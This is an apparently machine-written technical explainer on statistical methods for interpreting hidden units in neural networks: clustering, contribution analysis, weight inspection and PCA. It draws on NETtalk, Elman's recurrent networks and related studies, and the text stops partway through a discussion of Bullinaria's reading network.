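# Analysing hidden units in neural networks: clustering, contribution analysis and weight patterns

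## Hidden units and what can be measured about them

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Some units receive the input, others deliver the output, and most networks also have hidden units in between. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct or nearly correct, but it doesn't produce a written account of how the network performs its task. To develop such an account, researchers began applying ordinary multivariate statistics to the hidden units in the mid-1980s. Cluster analysis groups inputs by the hidden activity they produce. Contribution analysis multiplies that activity by the weights on the outgoing connections to show what each unit adds to the output. Researchers also looked for meaningful patterns in the weights themselves. These methods analyse different quantities, which largely determine what each method can find.

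### A network with one hidden layer

In a feedforward network activity runs in one direction, from the input units through the hidden units to the output units. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the standard equations. A hidden unit j first forms a weighted sum of the activity reaching it and subtracts a threshold:

sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ − θⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of input unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and θⱼ is the threshold. The unit then converts the sum into an activation between 0 and 1 by means of the logistic function, an S-shaped curve and the most familiar of the "sigmoid" functions:

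hⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sⱼ))

A summed input of 0 gives an activation of exactly 0.5. Large positive sums push the activation towards 1 and large negative ones towards 0. Each output unit k repeats the two steps, with hidden activations in place of inputs and its own weights vₖⱼ:

sₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ hⱼ − θₖ  and  yₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sₖ))

Many authors use a bias instead of a threshold; the bias is the threshold with its sign reversed. An input's activation pattern is the list of all the hidden activations for that input. The pattern is a point in a space with one dimension for each hidden unit, so a network with 300 hidden units has patterns in a 300-dimensional space.

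Networks have hidden layers because many tasks are impossible without them. Hinton's smallest example has two inputs and one output, which should switch on for (1, 1) and (0, 0) and stay off for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the inputs feed the output directly, the output unit needs a negative threshold to switch on for (0, 0). To stay off for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs two weights that are each no greater than that threshold. The sum of the weights is then below the threshold, so the unit also stays off for (1, 1), and no choice of weights and threshold works. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams write in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding supplied by the outside world.

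Training proceeds by error correction. Dawson's textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations*, lays out the cycle: start with small random weights, present an input, let activity run forward, compare each output with the desired one, change the weights so as to shrink the difference, and go on to the next input. The usual measure of error is half the sum of squared differences,

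E = ½ Σ (yₖ − dₖ)²

taken over all output units and all training cases, where dₖ is the desired output. For the output units the correction is straightforward. For a hidden unit there is no desired value to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the blame it should bear. This "credit assignment" problem held back multilayer networks until the 1980s, when backpropagation came into general use. Backpropagation sends the output errors backwards through the connections, so that the error attributed to a hidden unit is

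∂E/∂hⱼ = Σₖ (yₖ − dₖ) yₖ (1 − yₖ) vₖⱼ

for each training case. The factor yₖ(1 − yₖ) is the slope of the logistic curve at the output unit's current activation. No target for hⱼ appears anywhere in the formula. The hidden unit moves in whatever direction happens to reduce the output error, given the other weights at that moment.

### What the training data leave open

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines hidden units as those "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". It excludes the intermediate units of older perceptrons because an experimenter had fixed their input connections by hand, so nothing about them was learned.

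A hidden unit in a trained network can respond in the opposite way without changing the network's output. If we reverse the sign of every weight into the unit, along with the sign of its threshold, its activation changes from h to 1 − h on every input. If we then reverse its outgoing weight v and lower the output unit's threshold by v, the output is the same as before for every input, although the hidden unit now goes off for the class of inputs that used to turn it on.

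That change is fairly harmless because the distances between activation patterns stay the same, but other changes alter those distances. Splitting one hidden unit into two identical copies, each with half of the original outgoing weight, also leaves the output unchanged, but any difference between two inputs on that unit now counts twice in the squared distance between their patterns. An analysis based on distances could therefore give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) systematically treats how weight changes that preserve the function can alter the hidden layer by adding, duplicating and scaling features.

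Training runs do produce such variety. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane trained three networks on one small classification problem, using an algorithm that adds hidden units as needed. All three networks classified every training pattern correctly, with five or six hidden units each, but their solutions differed. The signs and sizes of the weights also varied between networks across the paper's problems.

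The link between a network's function and its hidden representation can be loose, most clearly in linear networks, whose units have no sigmoid. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and different functions with similar ones. A network can generalise well or tolerate noisy inputs without its hidden layer reflecting the task. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights, however, have little freedom left and must use task-specific representations. Because correct outputs alone do not guarantee that a hidden layer's structure is meaningful, that structure has to be measured.

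### Distributed representation and the limits of inspection

A network's hidden code is left open, so the network could in principle use one hidden unit for each thing it has to represent. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

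The distributed scheme is attractive because it generalises without extra mechanisms. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" uses many of the same units, the network's response to gorillas changes too. Similar patterns have similar effects, which is a decent reason to study the similarities between activation patterns.

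Hinton points out that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and a vocabulary, and that one can always invent a vocabulary under which the same network counts as local. A unit that is active for chimpanzees, gorillas and gibbons can be described as part of three distributed patterns or as a local unit for "ape". Distributed computations can also remain separate from one another. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives the example of two independent computations spread over every unit by a rotation of the axes. Each unit then takes part in both computations, but they still occupy separate sets of directions in activation space. The paper reports a similar separation in language models, where syntactic and semantic processing can be separated along such directions even though the same units participate in both.

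With a small enough network none of this matters much, because one can simply look. Rumelhart and colleagues' network for detecting mirror symmetry is the classic case. It has six binary inputs in a row, two hidden units and one output, which should come on when the row is symmetrical about its midpoint. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs, the method was legible in the weights:

- Within each hidden unit, the weights at mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign. A symmetrical row therefore sums to zero, the negative bias keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit comes on through its own positive bias.
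- On either side of the midpoint the weights stand in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Each of the eight possible half-rows thus produces a different sum, and only its own mirror image can cancel it.
- The two hidden units have the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetrical row turns one of them on, and that unit suppresses the output.

That is a complete explanation of a network with 14 weights and three biases. NETtalk, a network of the same period that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds, had 309 units and 18,629 connections by Hinton's count. Rosenberg (1987) wrote in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* that many earlier networks had been simple enough to understand by looking directly at their activations and weights. With hundreds of hidden units and tens or hundreds of thousands of weights, he wrote, detecting the underlying structure this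 way becomes difficult or impossible. Mozer and Smolensky wrote in *Skeletonization* that when you open up a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo".

Size is only one reason weight diagrams are hard to interpret. Shultz and Elman observe in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* that diagrams of learned weights occasionally give interesting insights, but that their most notable features are often the complexity of the pattern and how much it varies between networks trained on the same problem. Because of this variation, a reader also has to work out which features of a diagram are part of the solution and which are accidents of one training run.

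### Activations, weights and contributions

Statistical analysis needs a table of numbers, and a trained network offers a choice of three.

The table of activations has one row per input and one column per hidden unit. To fill it, a researcher switches learning off, presents the inputs one by one and records the hidden layer. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, works with a reading network of 300 hidden units and 12,744 input patterns, so his full table would hold some 3.8 million numbers. The table records how the hidden units respond to each input, but not how those responses affect the rest of the network. A hidden unit with outgoing weights close to zero hardly affects the output, but its activation may vary so much between inputs that it dominates the distances between rows. Bullinaria criticises several of the standard techniques for ignoring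 the output weights, and therefore the fact that some hidden units matter more than others.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives a small example of two networks that no analysis of hidden activations can tell apart. In both, a single positive input x feeds two hidden units through weights 1 and 2. The units pass positive sums on unchanged, without a sigmoid, so their activations are x and 2x. In network A both output weights are 1, and the output is x + 2x = 3x. In network B they are 1.5 and 0.75, and the output is 1.5x + 1.5x = 3x. The activations and output are the same for every positive input, but the second unit contributes two thirds of the output in A and half in B.

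Weights can be measured without presenting any inputs, because they are fixed once training stops. Hinton locates a network's long-term knowledge in the weights and the layout of the connections. But the weights alone do not show how the units behave on the inputs that occur in practice. Shultz and Elman note that a large weight has little effect if the sending unit is barely active. Mozer and Smolensky list other reasons why a unit with many large outgoing weights may not matter. Its effects may cancel one another. The units that receive them may already be near the flat end of the sigmoid, or may themselves have only small outgoing weights. Or the unit may have nearly the same activity on every input, in which case a constant bias could replace it.

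A contribution combines the two kinds of number. It is the sending unit's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to a receiving unit:

cₖⱼ = vₖⱼ hⱼ

Some authors also give each contribution a sign to show whether it pushes the output unit in the right direction. Every input produces one contribution for each pair of hidden unit and output unit, so the table becomes a three-dimensional block of inputs by hidden units by output units. Contributions reflect both the hidden unit's activation and the strength of its connection to the output unit. In Bullinaria's network, however, every output unit would add another 3.8 million numbers, and he remarks that an analyst has to reduce the contributions before visualising them.

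Multiplying weight by activation also loses information. A contribution of 0.5 may come from a weight of 1 and an activation of 0.5, or from a weight of 10 and an activation of 0.05. More importantly, a contribution measures only what is added to the receiving unit's summed input, before the sigmoid. A contribution of 2 raises the unit's activation from 0.27 to 0.73 if it moves the sum from −1 to 1, but by only about 0.002 if it moves the sum from 6 to 8. Contributions also don't measure the effect on any later layers.

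### A four-input example

The following toy network is small enough to put through each kind of analysis by hand. Its numbers are made up and come from no training run. It has four possible inputs, called A, B, C and D, three hidden units and one output unit. The output weights from hidden units 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 10 and 8, and the output unit's threshold is 9.25. For input A the summed input to the output unit is

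0.5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.5 − 9.25 = 1.2

and the other three follow in the same way.

| Input | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 | Summed input to output unit | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

If the output unit counts as on when its summed input is above zero (equivalently, when its activation is above 0.5), A and C switch it on and B and D do not.

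## Hierarchical clustering of activation patterns

Two inputs that produce the same hidden activity also produce the same output, however much they differ at the input layer. Hierarchical clustering extends this idea to inputs whose activation patterns are similar but not identical. It uses the distances between patterns to build a tree in which inputs with similar patterns share a branch. The tree helps mainly because there are too many distances to take in from a table. Even 48 patterns have 1,128 distances between them.

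### From activations to a tree

The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the activation pattern for every input.
2. If the inputs fall into categories of interest, average the patterns within each category. This step is optional and has its own dangers.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of patterns.
4. Merge the two closest patterns into a group.
5. Calculate the distance from the new group to everything else, merge the closest two items again, and continue until one group holds all the inputs.
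6. Draw the merges as a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join shows the distance at which it happened.

The analyst has to choose a distance. The usual one is the Euclidean distance,

d(A, B) = √ Σⱼ (hⱼ(A) − hⱼ(B))²

where hⱼ(A) is the activation of hidden unit j for input A. A common alternative is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns across the hidden units. It runs from 0 to 2 and ignores the overall level of activity, so a pattern and a fainter copy of it are at distance 0.

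The analyst also has to choose a linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group. Single linkage tends to produce long, straggling groups because one close pair is enough to merge two groups, while complete linkage favours compact ones. Rosenberg describes the same three rules but calls the average rule "centroid", a name that now usually refers to the distance between the groups' mean patterns.

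The four-input example gives these Euclidean distances:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C | | | 0.22 |

A joins B at a distance of 0.22, as C does D. The two pairs then join at 0.63 by single linkage (the distance from B to C), 0.82 by complete linkage (A to D) or 0.71 by average linkage. Using 1 − r as the distance gives a tree of the same shape, in which the pairs form at 0.12 and join at 1.94 by average linkage.

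In this network, however, A and C switch the output unit on, while B and D leave it off. The tree therefore groups inputs that produce different outputs. Hidden unit 1 varies most between inputs and so dominates the distances, although its output weight is only 0.5. Hidden unit 2 varies much less, but its output weight of 10 means that it determines whether the output unit switches on.

Rescaling the units can change the result. Suppose we divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which is 0.35 for unit 1 and 0.1 for unit 2, and leave out unit 3 because it is constant. A is now slightly closer to C (1.98) than to B (2.02), so A joins C, B joins D, and the tree agrees with the output. The clustering procedure gives no reason to prefer either tree, and the second agrees with the output only because of these particular numbers.

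### NETtalk

NETtalk is the standard example of the method on a real network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, give it a window of seven letters and train it to output the phoneme, or speech sound, of the middle one, with the three letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 in all. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Of these, 21 stand for articulatory features such as voicing and tongue height, and five for stress and syllable boundaries.

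The analysed network got 95% of phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any input, and most of the others were nearly silent. One unit responded only to vowels, but most units took part in more than one regularity, so examining them one at a time was of limited use.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter c pronounced as "k", and clustered the averages using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The letter was the next most important factor in grouping the vowels, while the consonants followed a mixed scheme that depended more on how similar they sounded.

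They repeated the procedure on three networks trained from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not find individual units with the same function in different networks. The trees nevertheless showed the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. This is probably the best argument for clustering in the early work, because clustering revealed a similarity between the networks that was not visible in their weights or individual units.

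Rosenberg analysed a version with a different output layer, which had 55 units, one for each phoneme and each of a few special symbols. The output code therefore carried no information about which phonemes resemble each other. He trained the network for ten passes through a selection from a 20,000-word pocket dictionary. (The paper gives the size of the selection as 11,000 words in one place and 16,000 in others; its total of 160,000 word presentations fits the larger figure.) On 1,000 words outside the training set, the network got 90% of the phonemes right and pronounced 49% of the words without error.

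Rosenberg recorded hidden activity on these 1,000 new words. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged the patterns over the windows in which that phoneme was the correct answer, leaving out those the network got wrong. Including them made no significant difference. He then correlated the 48 averages with one another and clustered them using 1 − r as the distance and what is now called average linkage. Complete linkage gave similar results.

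All the phonemes on one main branch were vowels, and all but two on the other were consonants. The vowels then divided by how far forward or back the tongue is. The vowels of "beat", "bit", "bet", "bake" and "bat" formed a front group, and the vowels of "boot", "book", "father", "bought" and "boat" formed a back group. The central vowels soon split off from the back group. The vowels divided next by tongue height. In the front group, for example, the vowels of "beat" and "bit" separated from those of "bake" and "bat", with "bet" in between.

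The consonants grouped mostly by the letter that typically spells them, and only weakly by place of articulation. One group contained the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", which have little in common as sounds but can all correspond to the letter t (as the "sh" sound does in "nation"). Another contained the two sounds of the letter x in "excess" and "examine".

#### The factor analysis and the confusions

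Rosenberg checked the vowel result with a factor analysis, which tries to explain many correlated variables by a few underlying factors. He analysed ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs because the tongue moves during them. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The low vowels of "caught", "father" and "bat" loaded most heavily on the first factor, the vowels of "boot" and "book" loaded on the second at about 0.9, and those of "beat" and "bit" loaded on the third at about 0.8. He interpreted the factors as lowness, backness and frontness, although the unstressed vowel of "women" also loaded on the third at 0.68, which he called an anomaly.

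He then used linear regression to predict each vowel's textbook place and height from its three loadings. Predicted and textbook values correlated at 0.96 for both. These are strong fits, but three predictors and ten vowels leave only six degrees of freedom. The factor analysis also used correlations from the same averaged patterns as the tree. Their agreement therefore shows that the vowel pattern does not depend on the clustering algorithm, but it adds no new observations of the network.

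The network's mistakes provide a more independent check. If similar vowels have similar hidden patterns, the network should confuse them more often than dissimilar ones. Rosenberg recorded how often the network guessed each phoneme for each target, and clustered the targets by their patterns of guesses. Apart from four pairs of consonants, the network confused few phonemes consistently, so there was little structure to analyse, but the vowels did fall into front, back and "not-high" groups. When he repeated the regression, now with four factors, the correlations with textbook place and height were 0.87 and 0.85, and both narrowly missed statistical significance. The errors are therefore consistent with the tree, but they are weak evidence for it. Rosenberg also found much of the vowel map in English spelling itself, so the structure may come partly from the spelling.

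#### Two trees for one task

Both NETtalk analyses separate vowels from consonants, but nearly all the groupings below that division differ. In the first, vowels group by letter and consonants more by sound, while in Rosenberg's analysis vowels group by sound and consonants by letter.

The studies differ in output code, training words, distance, linkage and categories. The output code could plausibly explain the disagreement over consonants. In the first network, similar consonants share articulatory output units, so the network has to produce similar outputs for them, while Rosenberg's network has a separate unit for each. The choice of categories probably matters more for the vowels. The first study puts the letter a in "bat" and the letter a in "father" in separate categories, although both have the same middle letter at the input. Rosenberg's average for a vowel pools all the letters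 that can spell it. These explanations are guesses, since neither study varied the choices one at a time. The disagreement is still a good reason to treat the lower branches of such a tree more cautiously than the top one.

Trees can also show how a network changes during training. In *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, Tenorio and Tom clustered letter-to-phoneme networks at five points during training on English and five during training on Spanish. They used the same distance scale in every plot, so branch heights can be compared between stages.

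### Elman's word-prediction network

In NETtalk, hidden activity depends only on the seven letters in the window. Elman (1990) applied clustering to a simple recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden activations as extra input at each step. The network's response to a word therefore also depends on the preceding words.

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled in templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food noun. The sentences were joined into a stream of 27,354 words without marking where each sentence ended. Each word was a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, so the codes did not show that "cat" is more like "dog" than like "smash". The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units that held the previous hidden activations, and 31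 output units. It was trained to predict the next word, with six passes through the stream.

The next word is never certain, so the network should be tested on how well it predicts the likelihood of each word. Elman compared its outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the output and frequency vectors was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

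He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden activations for every word. Averaging them over contexts gave one pattern of 150 numbers for each of the 29 words. Hierarchical clustering of these patterns produced a tree that divided first into verbs and nouns. The verbs split according to whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into food, breakable things and a small remaining group. The network could only have learned these distinctions from the order of the words, because it had no other information about them.

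In a footnote, Elman raises a serious objection, which he credits to Tony Plate. Hidden activity in any recurrent network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words. Their averaged activation patterns will therefore resemble each other even if the network has learned nothing, so a tree that groups words sensibly is weaker evidence of learning than it looks.

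As a check, Elman clustered all the individual patterns without averaging. He reported that the tree had the same upper structure, with each word now branching into its separate occurrences, and that no occurrence fell in another word's branch. This shows that the averages had not mixed up unlike patterns, but it doesn't fully answer Plate.

Groups of occurrences can lie close together for the same reason that their averages do. Testing whether training produced the grouping requires running the same analysis on an untrained network with random weights.

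In a further experiment, Elman gave a made-up word, "zog", a code that the network had never received, put it wherever "man" could occur in 10,000 new sentences, and ran the sentences through the frozen network. In the new tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Elman compares this with a reader guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. But since no learning took place, the position of "zog" must have come from the contexts in which it appeared, which is the effect that Plate described.

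Clustering the individual patterns also shows information that averaging removes. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end. Those at the end also grouped by the words before them, and the branch for "girl" was arranged similarly. A tree built from averages can't show this because it has a single leaf for "boy". An average can even be a pattern that no input produces. If half of a category's inputs produce the pattern (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5).

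In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. Their cluster analyses showed that the hidden patterns encoded information about the whole path through the grammar where it was relevant to predicting the next element. Elman notes a limitation of this method, which is that a cluster tree doesn't preserve the order in which the patterns occurred. He suggests following the network's movement along principal components instead.

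### Clustering units instead of inputs

An analyst can cluster the columns of the activation table as easily as its rows. The result is a tree of hidden units with similar roles. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, describes each unit by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs:

vₖ = (r(x₁, hₖ), …, r(x_M, hₖ), r(hₖ, y₁), …, r(hₖ, y_N))

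Here r(x₁, hₖ) is the correlation, over all data samples, between the first input and the activation of unit k, and r(hₖ, y₁) is the correlation between that activation and the first output. M and N are the numbers of inputs and outputs. In a network that recognises handwritten digits in 14 × 14-pixel images, each unit has 196 correlations with pixels and 10 with the digit outputs.

Since the direction of a hidden unit's response is arbitrary, Watanabe treats two units as having the same role if their vectors are equal or exactly opposite. Before clustering, an algorithm repeatedly picks a unit at random and gives its vector whichever sign makes it more similar to the other units' vectors.

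For the clustering Watanabe uses Ward's method, which merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance of units from their group's mean. The increase from merging groups C₁ and C₂ is

|C₁| |C₂| / (|C₁| + |C₂|) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

where |C₁| and |C₂| are the numbers of units in the groups and m₁ and m₂ are their mean vectors. The first factor grows with the size of the groups, so merging two large groups costs more than merging two small ones at the same distance. Each group's mean vector then serves as a description of its role.

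Watanabe cut the digit network's tree at 4, 8 and 16 groups. At the coarsest level, one group responded to dark pixels where a 6 would be drawn and to light ones where a 7 would be. It correlated positively with the output for "6" and negatively with the output for "7". Another responded to a region shaped like a 0 and correlated most with the output for "0". Some groups were harder to describe. One correlated negatively with a region shaped like a 9 and positively with the outputs for "2" and "6", and it split into three smaller groups with different correlations.

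A second network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of prices. At the coarsest level of clustering, its hidden units formed three groups that correlated similarly with the three outputs but differently with the inputs. One group correlated most strongly with prices one month earlier and one, two and three years earlier, which suggests that it detects seasonal patterns. Another depended about equally on nearly all months. A tree based only on the output correlations would not have shown this difference.

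Including the outputs partly solves the problem in the four-input example, where hidden unit 2 has a correlation of 0.99 with the output and hidden unit 1 only 0.28. Watanabe calls these correlations "effects", which is too strong, because a unit with no outgoing weights that copied hidden unit 2 would have the same correlation of 0.99 but no effect on the output.

The method also does not determine the number of groups. Watanabe regards the full tree as an advantage over earlier methods, which required a number in advance, but concedes that no criterion identifies the best clustering, because interpretability has no mathematical definition. Choosing is harder for larger networks, because the tree has more levels and a group may contain units from distant layers.

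### Clustering without averages in image networks

The early studies averaged activation patterns partly because computing power was limited and partly because a tree with 27,000 leaves is unreadable. Another solution is to find groups of individual inputs first, then build a tree from the groups. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) for ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. They used 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet classes.

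Their method finds regions of activation space where images are crowded together. It estimates the density around each image from the distances to its nearest neighbours and locates the local peaks. It then assigns every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density. It merges two peaks if the dip between them is too shallow to distinguish from statistical noise, a test that ordinary hierarchical clustering lacks. The class labels are used only afterwards, to describe the groups.

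At the input, the photographs formed two main groups, roughly the light and the dark ones. By layer 34 this division had disappeared, leaving a single peak. Two large peaks appeared at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts, and they still held 97% of the images at layer 142. In the last ten or so layers they broke up into peaks for individual classes.

Doimo and colleagues measured how well the peaks matched the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. The index reached only 0.22 for the division into animals and artefacts, so the two large peaks matched that division rather loosely. For the 300 classes, it rose from 0 to 0.55 in the final layers. They then built a dendrogram of the animal peaks in the last layer, using the density at the dip between two peaks to measure how close they were. Mammals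 separated from other animals, and similar breeds of dog lay close together. The network was trained to tell the classes apart, but the targets contained no information about which classes are related.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, also cluster the responses of a whole layer to individual inputs. They use HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that can leave inputs unassigned if they belong to no dense group. In image networks, a unit usually has a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. Bäuerle et al. summarise this grid, for example by its mean, so that a feature counts as the same wherever it appears.

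A unit that ranges from 0 to 10 isn't necessarily more important than one that ranges from 0 to 1, because the next layer's weights can make up for the difference. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each unit's activations by their largest absolute value. This keeps 0 at 0, so a 0 still means the feature is absent. The rescaling is sensible, but it removes only one source of distortion. In the four-input example, clustering still joins A to B after rescaling, because the rescaling doesn't use the output weights.

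### Checking a tree

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any data, even data with no groups. For example, if four inputs lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, complete linkage can join 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 at a distance of 1, then join the two pairs at a distance of 3. The dendrogram shows two tight, well-separated pairs, although 2 is as close to 3 as it is to 1. Three pairs tie for the first merge, and joining 2 to 3 first would give a different tree. The left-to-right order of the leaves doesn't reliably show which inputs are similar either, since the two branches at any join can swap places without changing the tree.

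A common way to check a tree is to compare it with the original distances. The tree distance between two inputs is the height at which their branches first meet, and the cophenetic correlation is the correlation between tree distances and original distances over all pairs. It is 0.63 for the evenly spaced inputs, a sign that the tree has distorted the data. It is 0.97 for A, B, C and D, so that tree summarises the distances faithfully, even though it groups the inputs differently from the output. A high cophenetic correlation therefore shows that the tree represents distances in the activation space accurately, but not that those distances matter to the network's computation.

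Another check is to resample the inputs, recalculate any category averages, build a new tree, and repeat this many times. A branch that reappears in nearly every tree doesn't depend on a few unusual inputs. For NETtalk, the analyst would draw new sets of words and count how often, say, the front vowels end up together. Changing the distance measure or the linkage method similarly tests whether the tree depends on the analyst's choices, as when Rosenberg tried complete linkage.

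Resampling the inputs doesn't change the weights, so even a perfectly stable branch could be an accident of one training run. To check this, the analyst has to retrain the network from new random weights, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with their three networks.

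## Principal components, scaling and discriminant analysis on one reading network

A cluster tree shows which activation patterns are close together, but not where they lie in activation space. Principal components analysis (PCA) and related methods plot the patterns as points by reducing dozens or hundreds of dimensions to two or three. This loses information, and the methods differ in what they preserve. PCA keeps as much of the variance as it can, multidimensional scaling keeps the order of the distances, and discriminant analysis keeps the separation between groups the analyst has chosen.

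### How PCA works

PCA rotates the axes of activation space. The first new axis points in the direction in which the patterns vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, which has a row and a column for every hidden unit:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₐ (hᵢ(a) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(a) − h̄ⱼ)

Here hᵢ(a) is the activation of hidden unit i for input a, and h̄ᵢ is that unit's mean over all inputs. Many textbooks also divide by the number of inputs, which rescales every entry equally. An entry is positive if the two units tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Each diagonal entry is one unit's variance.

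The new axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions u that it stretches without turning:

S u = λ u

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. Because S is symmetric, its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the hidden units, so dividing an eigenvalue by this total gives the component's share of the variance. The position of input a on a component is the weighted sum Σᵢ uᵢ (hᵢ(a) − h̄ᵢ).

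In the four-input example, the variances of the three hidden units are 0.50, 0.04 and 0, and the covariance of units 1 and 2 is 0.02. The first component accounts for 93% of the variance and points almost exactly along hidden unit 1. A and B lie at 0.40 and 0.30 on it, and C and D at −0.30 and −0.40. Only the second component, which accounts for the other 7%, separates A and C, which switch the output on, from B and D, which do not. A plot of the first component alone would not show this separation.

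### Following a sentence through activation space

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) used PCA to trace the path of a simple recurrent network through activation space as it processed a sentence. The network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word, as in his earlier experiment, but the sentences now included relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, and each verb required, allowed or ruled out a direct object. The codes for the words contained no information about these grammatical properties.

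The network could not learn the task from the full mixture of sentences. Elman therefore started with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones to 75% in three steps. After training, he froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences. The average cosine between its outputs and the actual probabilities of the next word was 0.852.

Elman then calculated the principal components of the hidden activations and plotted the path of each sentence along them, word by word. The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the first nouns differ and the next three words are the same. The two paths stay apart through those three words and come together at the main verb, once the subject's number no longer matters. In "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the gap closes sooner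 because nothing comes between subject and verb.

Components 1 and 3 separated the verbs "walks", "sees" and "chases", which differ in whether they take an object, and separated subject nouns from object nouns. Components 1 and 11 showed the embedding of clauses. A relative clause followed roughly the same path as the main clause but shifted, and a relative clause inside another one was shifted again. This representation degraded after about three levels of embedding.

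Principal components are ordered by variance, so component 11 carries less than any of the ten before it, and an analyst who kept only the top few would have missed the embedding. But Elman found the useful components by looking through them, and 70 components form 2,415 pairs, so some pair will probably separate any handful of sentences. He reports that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which helps his case, but a comparison with an untrained network would make it much stronger.

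### A network that makes no mistakes on its training words

Bullinaria applied clustering, PCA and several other methods to a single trained network, so the differences between his results come from the methods. The network is a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters. Its output layer has two sets of 38 units, with one unit per phoneme in each, because a letter can stand for no phonemes, one or two (like the x in "box"). He trained it on 2,998 one-syllable words. It learned to pronounce all of them correctly, including the irregular ones, and got 98.8% of 166 made-up words right.

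This perfect record makes the comparison useful, because an analysis that places a training word among words with a different vowel sound has missed something the network learned.

Bullinaria gave the network 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needs, because he wanted to study the effects of damage and needed a network that would degrade gradually. He repeated parts of the analysis on a version with 30.

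#### What clustering got wrong

He first averaged the hidden activity for each of the 65 main letter-to-phoneme correspondences and clustered the averages. Vowels, consonants and silent letters formed sensible groups, with a few exceptions, such as the k pronounced "k", which was grouped with the silent letters. Some vowels grouped by letter and others by sound, so this tree combines two principles that appeared in separate NETtalk trees.

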